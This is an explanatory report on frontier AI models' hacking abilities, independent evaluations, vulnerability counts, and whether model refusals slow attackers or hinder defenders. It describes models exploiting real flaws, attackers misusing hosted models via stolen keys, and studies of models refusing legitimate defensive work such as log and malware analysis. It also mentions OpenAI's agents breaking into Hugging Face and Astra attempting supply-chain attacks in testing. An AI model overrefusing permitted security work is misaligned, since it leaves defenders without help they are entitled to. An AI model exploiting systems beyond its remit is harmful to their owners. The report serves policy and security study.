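Outsiders have confirmed the central claim that the newest models can find serious, previously unknown flaws in major software and exploit some of them. Google and Mozilla have fixed flaws that the models found. A British government institute has watched models take over simulated networks, and a private firm has watched them break into real products. But the companies' own reports are still the main evidence for the biggest counts of flaws and for OpenAI's claim that Astra can defeat hardened targets, and even accurate claims can serve as advertising.

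### "Fear-based marketing"

The best-known accusation came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who said in April 2026 that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" for Claude Mythos. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing" to warn about the model while restricting it to a few organisations. He compared Anthropic to someone who is about to drop a bomb on people and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

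Anthropic had just promised $100 million in credits for Glasswing partners and other participants to use Mythos Preview. Once the credits ran out, it planned to charge $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The credits also worked as a free trial for some of the largest technology companies. Anthropic donated another $4 million to open-source security organisations, which is harder to explain as marketing.

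Altman also said that some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and that OpenAI would lean towards wider releases. But OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for its highest access tiers only about a week before the newsletter reported his remarks. In June it limited the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, CyberMaterial reported, and in November it again started with a small group when it released GPT-6 Cyber. With its own models, OpenAI made much the same decision that Altman had mocked. Both companies may have seen a real danger, or they may have noticed that exclusivity attracts customers.

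OpenAI wants security customers. Shao reports that it hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, with a background in cybersecurity software. All three leading AI companies now sell security tools, so each gains when customers believe that AI-assisted attacks are coming and that only a leading model can defend against them.

Restricting a model loses a company sales but brings it publicity, so outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone whether the danger is real. Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This stops a company from quietly adding later discoveries to an earlier total. Until the document is released, though, the hash doesn't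 show that the flaw is real or serious.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so its results are a good check on the marketing. Its best-known hacking test is "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulation that OpenAI cites in its advertising. The institute built it because shorter exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

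The table shows how many of ten runs each model completed. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results of only ten runs.

| Model | Completed runs out of 10 | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 7–65% |
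| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 35–93% |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first GPT-5.5 result. The UK AI Security Institute reports the later one and the result for the newer Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports Sol's result and compares it with GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10. If Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. Sol is probably better than GPT-5.5, but ten runs are too few to say by how much, and a one-run lead over Mythos Preview is too small to show that Sol is better than that model.

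The two Mythos Preview results also show that versions of a model with the same name can differ widely in ability. The newer version completed twice as many runs as the earlier one. It was also the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On the institute's shorter expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In the institute's later test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on shorter tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score fell by about 4.4 points between the two reports, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, though the tasks may not have been identical.

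These results bear on Altman's accusation. Anthropic hadn't invented the jump in ability, because a government body saw it too. But the institute also concluded from GPT-5.5's results that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. This could mean that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic's launch suggested, or that abilities like these were spreading as fast as Anthropic had warned. Both are probably partly true, since Epoch AI found that harder tests of exploit writing showed a difference between the two models.

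All of these attacks took place under easy conditions. The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with a foothold inside them. The UK AI Security Institute says its simulations also lack active defenders and security tools, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A completed run therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack without help, but not whether a competent security team would have noticed partway through and cut the connection.

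In the UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, officials who are trying out leading models in the government's own cyber defence make a similar point about benchmarks in general. They warn that tests in artificial environments reveal only a limited amount about real use.

### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular, the security firm whose exercises figured in Anthropic's incidents, uses real products as targets in its newest test, FrontierCyber. According to its paper *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, these are ordinary software and hardware that anyone can buy or download, with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal that Irregular can verify, such as running a command on the target, and has to work out how to achieve it. Depending on the challenge, it may need to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

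Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by how hard the firm had expected each challenge to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match how hard the challenges were for these models. That's a reason to trust the overall improvement, which appears in all three lower groups, more than any claim about which level a model has reached.

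Some of Astra's successes involved serious flaws. It found a previously unknown one in a widely used open-source database and used it to run its own code on the server. The attack worked on several versions, including the newest. An attacker would need network access to the server and could then read any data the database process could reach. Astra also found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them on an up-to-date phone.

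In a third success, Astra used a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. With the sandbox on, Astra would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, barely above Sol's 51%. Unless refusals held both scores down, Astra has improved more at breaking into systems than at evading detection, and simulations without defenders would not show the difference.

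Irregular isn't as independent as a government institute. It worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, thanks the company in its report, and needs access to unreleased models to keep doing this work. Still, it did more than repeat OpenAI's claims. It reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which doesn't help OpenAI's case for its own rating.

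### The hardened-target claim

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level that requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help. Irregular's results support part of that rating, since they show that Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws in real products. The evidence on hardened targets comes from OpenAI's own experts, who supervised the successful attacks on a browser and an operating system. The security vendor Socket, in its analysis *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, cautions against treating Irregular's and OpenAI's evaluations as one.

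OpenAI's and Irregular's results can both be right. OpenAI let Astra use dozens of agents and spend more than a day on the browser, and a model that succeeds with those resources may fail with fewer. The targets also differed, and only Irregular reports how often Astra failed.

A model that fails every challenge in Irregular's top tier might still succeed occasionally against such targets, because the tier has only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each one, independently of the others, would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Failing all seven does make routine success very unlikely.

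Later evidence comes from the Linux kernel. In Google's kernelCTF competition, people try to attack a hardened version of the kernel with many optional parts removed. Of the 948 working exploits that OpenAI announced in November, 21 also gave full control in that environment, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Competitors had demonstrated 26 such exploits there in all of 2026.

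OpenAI ran this test too, but it didn't choose the target's protections. The result is impressive compared with a year of human competition. About 98% of the exploits didn't get full control there, which also shows how much hardening helps. The test covered only one operating system, and it concerns OpenAI's later security work, not Astra as tested in September.

Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that OpenAI's best models can sometimes defeat a hardened system. They can't yet confirm that Astra could do this across "many" critical systems when OpenAI rated it. The rating makes sense as a precaution, but outsiders still mostly have to take OpenAI's word that it describes what Astra can do. Once the makers of the unnamed browser and operating system have fixed the flaws, they could change that by confirming which versions Astra attacked and which protections were on.

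OpenAI has reasons both to avoid a Critical rating and to give one. The rating obliges the company to slow down and pay for stronger safeguards. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber this rating, and a security team choosing between products may well take "Critical" as a recommendation.

### Counting real flaws

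A claim about a real flaw is easier to check than a benchmark score, because someone outside the company has to fix the flaw. But the process has several stages: the model suggests a flaw, someone reproduces it, someone may write a working exploit, the maintainers accept the report, and they release a fix. Companies count flaws at different stages when they report their totals.

| Model | What the company announced | How far others have confirmed it |
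|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 flaws in Firefox | Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Thousands of unknown flaws | Maintainers fixed the three that Anthropic described at launch; Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Two flaws in V8, over 400 in an unnamed kernel, and others | Google fixed CVE-2026-15903, one of the two in V8 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 unknown flaws in Firefox | Mozilla rated them high severity and began fixing them, according to OpenAI |
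| GPT-6 Cyber | Working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them unknown | OpenAI's staff reviewed the findings and reported flaws to the maintainers, with proposed fixes |

Anthropic's strongest evidence for its claim to have found "thousands" of flaws was three examples. Besides the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which a huge number of programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the error. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

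Three examples can't confirm a total of thousands of flaws, particularly when Anthropic picked them. Mozilla's 271 fixes, which shipped in Firefox 150 in April, are better evidence because they come from one thoroughly tested program and Mozilla had to accept each flaw as real. They make it believable that a search across every major operating system and browser would turn up thousands, but they don't show how many of those would be as serious as Anthropic says.

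Anthropic had already shown the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.6 found its 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, working with Mozilla's researchers. Anthropic reports that the 14 flaws Mozilla rated high severity equaled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

OpenAI's claim about CVE-2026-15903 is the easiest to check because CVE numbers refer to entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Google fixed it in mid-July, weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could have used it by getting someone to open a malicious web page. The model also found a second V8 flaw that could be combined with the first to escape the *heap sandbox*, a barrier inside V8.

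Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) made this sound slightly worse than it was by describing the pair as a way to escape "the browser's sandbox". Chrome has another sandbox around V8, and an attacker would still have to get out of that one to take over the computer.

OpenAI's other August claims are harder to judge. They include at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel. OpenAI didn't name the products because it was still working with others on repairs. Withholding the names protects users and isn't suspicious, but nobody outside that process can check the numbers in the meantime. If the kernel was Linux, some of its flaws may also be among the 948 announced in November, so adding the two totals could count some flaws twice.

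### The 81 and the 948

The two GPT-6 Cyber totals deserve different amounts of trust. OpenAI says Firefox's maintainers rated the 81 flaws themselves. Bot Mutiny relays a Crypto Briefing report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security notice for Firefox 159, though Bot Mutiny hadn't checked the notice. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented this, since these notices are public. OpenAI also showed that 30 flaws Mozilla already knew about were more serious than Mozilla had thought, which helps in deciding what to fix first.

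The Linux total counts exploits that worked in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated system that searches the kernel's code for flaws, confirms them, exploits them and writes patches. The title overstates the result, because generating a patch doesn't by itself remove a path to root (full control of a Linux machine). The maintainers must also accept the patch, and people must install it.

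The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote full exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known. All 948 exploits require the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine, so none of them alone lets a stranger break in over the internet. They matter most on shared servers, or as the second step of a larger attack.

Within those limits, the count looks reliable. A working exploit is much better evidence than a model flagging code that looks dangerous. OpenNET reports that the exploits worked on standard versions of Linux with their usual protections switched on. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that people reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent reports to the maintainers.

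It's less clear which model produced the results. Shao and Axios attribute them to GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI compares the 948 exploits with 166 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it used the same surrounding software for both. If so, the increase comes mostly from the model. But a security team that buys access to GPT-6 Cyber doesn't automatically get that software, and would probably find less without it.

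The cost may be the most important figure. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on computing at its own list prices, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. OpenNET compares this with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit at hacking contests. The comparison makes the model look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the $1,280 leaves out the cost of the staff who built the system and reviewed the results, while a prize has to cover the winner's time and failed attempts. But even five times that amount would be well below the smallest prize.

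### What Linux maintainers see

Software maintainers are the best people to judge whether AI finds real flaws, since they have to deal with the reports and don't profit from the models. For a while, many of them thought it didn't. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws because people kept sending worthless AI-written reports.

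AI bug reports then suddenly improved, according to Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel maintainers. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said in an interview reposted as *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*. He said the security teams of other open-source projects were seeing the same thing.

Willy Tarreau, another longtime kernel maintainer, said in March that the kernel's security mailing list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. He said most of them were solid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos Preview, so the change didn't depend on the models that the companies have described as too dangerous to release.

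Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected in May that people using similar AI tools were reporting the same flaws over and over. He asked them to write a patch as well, instead of sending "a random report with no real understanding". According to new kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs that the sender has mistaken for security problems.

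A large total of bugs can overstate the number of vulnerabilities, because a real bug may be of no use to an attacker. If the total includes flaws nobody has tried to exploit, it could shrink a lot once the maintainers look at them. OpenAI's 948 exploits would all be useful to an attacker, because each one gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The maintainers also can't confirm flaws quickly. The 948 flaws alone would fill the kernel's security list for three to six months if they arrived as separate reports at March's pace. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". So a slow confirmation is only weak evidence that a reported flaw isn't real.

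OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which helps open-source teams find and fix flaws, ran into the same limit. More than 30 projects have joined, including cURL, Python and Go. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a first five-day sprint found hundreds of issues but got only dozens of patches accepted.

### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

If an old or free model can find the flaws that a company attributes to its newest one, the flaws are still real, but the reason for restricting the new model is weaker. The best test would be to give the cheaper model the whole program, with no hint about where to look, and count both the flaws it finds and its false alarms. Showing it only the few faulty lines would make the test much easier, because most of the work is picking those lines out of the kernel's 40 million. The tester should also show it repaired code, since a model that calls all code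 dangerous would flag every real flaw too.

The duplicate reports on the kernel's mailing list are a rough version of this experiment. People working independently, with tools anyone could get, kept finding the same flaws. Torvalds now advises people to assume that if they found a bug with AI, somebody else has too. Kroah-Hartman runs his own bug-finding system on a desktop computer. Much cheaper models must therefore be able to find at least some of what the restricted models find, though none of this shows that a cheaper model has found a particular flaw from Anthropic's or OpenAI's lists.

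Open-weight models aren't far behind either. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's internal tests put them six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking, and the institute has since measured a smaller gap. The newer result covers leading models only up to February 2026, and the institute warns that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

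The newest models seem to improve on earlier ones much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's exploit test but could hardly ever exploit them, while Mythos Preview usually could. In Linux, the number of exploits rose from Sol's 166 to 948 within about four months. Anthropic also says that people without security training can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. That would matter more than any total, because these people couldn't have done it before.

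Companies therefore have a better case for restricting exploit writing than for restricting the search for flaws. Anthropic's rules have moved that way: Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks exploits. The case for restricting exploit writing weakens with time, however. If open models keep following by less than ten months and a company withholds a model in April because it can write exploits, people could download a model with the same ability by the following February.

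## Do refusals hold back attackers more than defenders?

Who is held back more depends on what the model refuses to do. The published evidence suggests that refusing to write exploits slows attackers down for a while, whereas refusing to analyse malware, read attack logs or help secure a system mostly hurts defenders. The evidence about defenders is much better, because researchers can send a model legitimate requests and count the refusals, but they have no similar way to count the attackers who give up or switch to another model.

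### An investigation that leading models refused

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code. Fortune later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

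The refusals were probably mistakes even by Anthropic's own definition, since it classes log analysis and taking malware apart as benign.

In *The safety penalty*, written for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that such refusals are especially harmful during an attack, because each one forces an analyst to go back to working by hand while the attacker continues at full speed. He advises security teams to track how often models refuse them and to have another model ready.

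Bianco also writes that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company saw an advantage in the switch, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. It added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

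The refusals therefore seem to have done little damage in this case, but Hugging Face is unusually well prepared, since hosting open-weight models is its business. A school district probably couldn't set up an open-weight model during a break-in. An approved account with fewer restrictions would help, but the district would have to apply before it needed one.

### How often models refuse defenders

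Axios gave no figure for the high refusal rates it reported in August. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest academic count, based on 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

The rates varied much more by task:

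| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition more often than those that didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). This makes some sense, because an attacker can also claim to have permission.

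These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues used software to detect refusals, and in a sample of 200 answers it counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Some of the requests were also less clearly defensive than the paper implies. For example, one refused request was for a tool to try default passwords across a whole network, which a reasonable safeguard might well stop. All three models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about which tasks models refuse than about how often current models refuse.

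Newer models have been less obstructive in some tests. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 150 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. On a sample of the benign questions, the models gave full help in 199 of 200 cases.

The eight models also gave full help in 301 of the 400 cases (75%) where the question was ambiguous. In another 76, they gave some help but held back the most usable part. They refused outright in nine, and the provider blocked the answer in 14, ten of which involved Sol. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the cases where the user got less than they asked for.

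Forum questions are easier for a safeguard to handle than a real investigation because they are short and don't come with thousands of lines of attack code. Yang and colleagues also found that full help with the ambiguous questions fell from 75% to 58% when they added made-up refusals earlier in the conversation. Full help with benign questions fell from 199 cases in 200 to 180 after a longer conversation that worked through the task in stages. Security workers often spend hours on one problem, so tests with single questions may understate how often models fail to help them.

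Refusals can also vary a lot between runs. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how well models find flaws in code and websites, reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of five runs. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but it is hard for a company to make routine use of a tool that refuses about half the time.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that high refusal rates did not reliably protect the most sensitive targets, which makes those rates harder to accept. The researchers asked eight models, working as agents, to attack harmless practice servers that appeared to have real web addresses. Five refused between 85% and 100% of the time.

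The researchers then tested agents in realistic settings based on the websites of governments, hospitals, power companies and transport systems, where they think agents should always refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. The researchers wanted agents to check what the target was and then refuse, but agents did this in only 18 of 800 runs.

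All eight models are older than Fable 5 and Astra, so the rates may no longer apply. But the study shows that a model that refuses often doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless target but none of the realistic ones.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about five in six blocked requests would be legitimate.

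The filter could still do more good than harm if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, more than 5.2 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one causes. A successful attack can cost millions, while many blocked users lose only a few minutes. But a blocked attacker may get the same help elsewhere. If that happens with nine in ten of the blocked malicious requests, the filter has prevented only 9.5 of them rather than 95, and stopping each of those must prevent more than 52 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request causes.

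A simple count also treats every attacker as equally dangerous. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small number of capable groups cause much of the harm, while the benefits to defenders are spread over many people. They propose judging a request by its technical content rather than its stated purpose. A company would weigh how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how harmful that attack could be against how useful the answer is to defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

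This approach would help with a request like Hugging Face's, which includes a lot of attack code but asks only for an explanation of what happened. But it wouldn't help a company tell the shop's developer from the thief.

Vetting lets known defenders skip the filter, so the filter wrongly blocks fewer legitimate requests. If approved users make 80% of the legitimate requests, the filter checks only the remaining 1,980 and wrongly blocks 99 of them. The effect on attackers depends on whether any of them get hold of an approved account.

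| | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter for everyone | 495 | 95 | 5 |
| Vetting, with no misused accounts | 99 | 95 | 5 |
| Vetting, with 20 malicious requests sent from approved accounts | 99 | 76 | 24 |

In the last row, the number of honest users who run into trouble falls by four fifths, but almost five times as many malicious requests get an answer. Vetting is therefore a clear improvement only if the accounts are secure and someone monitors their use. It also doesn't help the honest users who still run into trouble, who are likely to include students, hobbyists and small firms.

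### Attackers who got help

Anthropic has published the most detailed cases. In November 2025 it reported a spying campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and used Claude to carry out much of the attack.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts, including that group's, that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

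Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts in the sample aren't typical. Even so, hundreds of attackers got useful work out of a hosted model before they lost access to it.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

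| Who | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group, probably linked to the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Took email from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Broke into two companies and found new flaws in a major security product |
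| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Took 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and AI access keys from another |

In each case, Claude helped with part of the operation before Anthropic stepped in, so Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's real-time checks had missed a lot. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily protected models. All these groups used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

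This is some of the best evidence that strong safeguards work, although it has limits. Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and it was offline for part of that time. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Attackers could also easily use Anthropic's other models instead, so they may have had little reason to try to get past Fable's safeguards.

The safeguards also targeted the writing of advanced exploits, which most of these attackers didn't need. Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices that nobody had updated, and the model let a few people do work that used to take a team. Blocking advanced exploits would not prevent much of that work.

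OpenAI's published cases contain less about hacking. Those in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are about scams, targeting and influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes one in which ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned about a wider set of covert operations because the same person also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on them. A refusal can therefore be more useful if the company also investigates the account.

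OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage several social media accounts. Many honest programmers ask for similar code, so there would have been little reason to refuse.

### Would attackers just use another model?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a malicious group may use different models at different stages of its work. Bianco writes that after the leading companies banned state-sponsored groups, those groups moved to models on their own computers, but he gives no numbers.

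Attackers who are refused can turn to open-weight models. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of how far those models lag behind still hold, a refusal by the best public model keeps an ability from attackers for less than a year.

Open-weight models refuse some requests. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GLM-5 fully helped with 38 of the 50 ambiguous questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 fully helped with 47. But nobody can enforce an open-weight model's refusals once people have downloaded it, and people with enough skill can remove them.

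Some attackers go to great trouble to get into Claude, which suggests that free models aren't as useful to them. The French-speaking activist spent a month working entirely with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Criminals now buy and sell such keys. The attacker who targeted 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

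Stolen keys also weaken any safeguard that depends on knowing who the customer is. The thief's activity appears to come from the key's owner, who may have a clean record or even approval for security work. If the company blocks the account, it cuts off the victim as well as the thief. Safeguards based on the content of requests don't have this weakness.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that the language's developers released fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their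 sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. Nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

As far as anyone knows, defenders fixed the flaws before attackers used them, since the fixes came out before the first reported attacks. That supports letting models search for flaws, which Fable 5.1 does for any user. If the shop's software is written in PHP, its developer benefited from the audit without asking a model for anything. The developer only had to install an update, which didn't require an exploit.

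It's less clear that refusals helped. Somebody had a working exploit within five days, so refusals by the leading public models didn't prevent one. They may have reduced the number of people who could write one, which would fit the lack of mass attacks. But quick updates and the limits on access to websites could also explain why there were no mass attacks, and five days is a short time to judge.

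It also matters whether the auditors used the public models or versions with fewer restrictions. If they used the public models, the safeguards didn't hinder important defensive work. Vetting gave defenders a head start over attackers with ordinary accounts if the auditors used the less restricted versions. Either case would support the companies' approach, but only the second would show that vetting was necessary.

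### Time for defenders, or a burden on them?

People who favour strict refusals can argue that delaying attackers may be enough, even if refusals don't stop all of them. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, for example, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that the model had found in Firefox. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against an updated browser, however good open-weight models become. Attackers who can't use the best models must also spend time and money on stolen keys or their own hardware, and less skilled ones may not manage either. Since AI is especially useful to people who couldn't attack anyone without it, keeping it from them could prevent a lot of harm.

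The opposing argument is that refusals mostly restrict people who follow rules. An honest security worker can't use stolen keys, may not be allowed to run a foreign open-weight model, and often needs an answer the same day. The most dangerous groups have money, expertise and patience, so they are the most able to find alternatives. Much of what attackers want from a model is also ordinary programming that no safeguard would block. On this view, strict refusals make a company's public models safer mainly by moving misuse to other models, which the company doesn't have to answer for.

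The first argument is stronger for exploits, because the best models are still much better at them than other models and most defenders can do without them. The second is stronger for analysing attacks and securing systems, because help with those tasks is much more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Several measurements could show which argument describes most attackers.

| What to measure | If refusals buy time | If attackers go elsewhere |
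|---|---|---|
| What attackers do after a company blocks or bans them | Many stop or slow down | Most soon continue with another account or model |
| Which models investigators find behind real attacks | Attackers adopt open-weight models only as those catch up | Attackers move to them as soon as safeguards become stricter |
| How long after a fix the first attacks come, across many flaws | The time stops shrinking when the best models refuse exploits | It keeps shrinking at the same rate |
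| How well volunteers do on practice targets with different models | Those with an unrestricted leading model do much better than those with an open-weight one | The two groups do about equally well |

The volunteer study would be the easiest to interpret, because researchers could randomly assign people to models. It should include both beginners and experts, since refusals may hold back one but not the other. Researchers could also give a third group of volunteers the public version of the leading model, to measure how much help its safeguards block.

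To measure how much refusals hinder defenders, companies would have to report how many requests from verified security workers their public products block, broken down by task, and how much time those workers lose. Outside reviewers could also estimate how many blocked requests were malicious by checking a random sample. These figures would replace the invented ones in the filter example.

AI companies already have some of the data they would need to answer this question. Anthropic, for example, let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for flaws but kept its block on exploits. It could compare how many attackers it caught, and how many complaints it received from defenders, in the months before and after that change.
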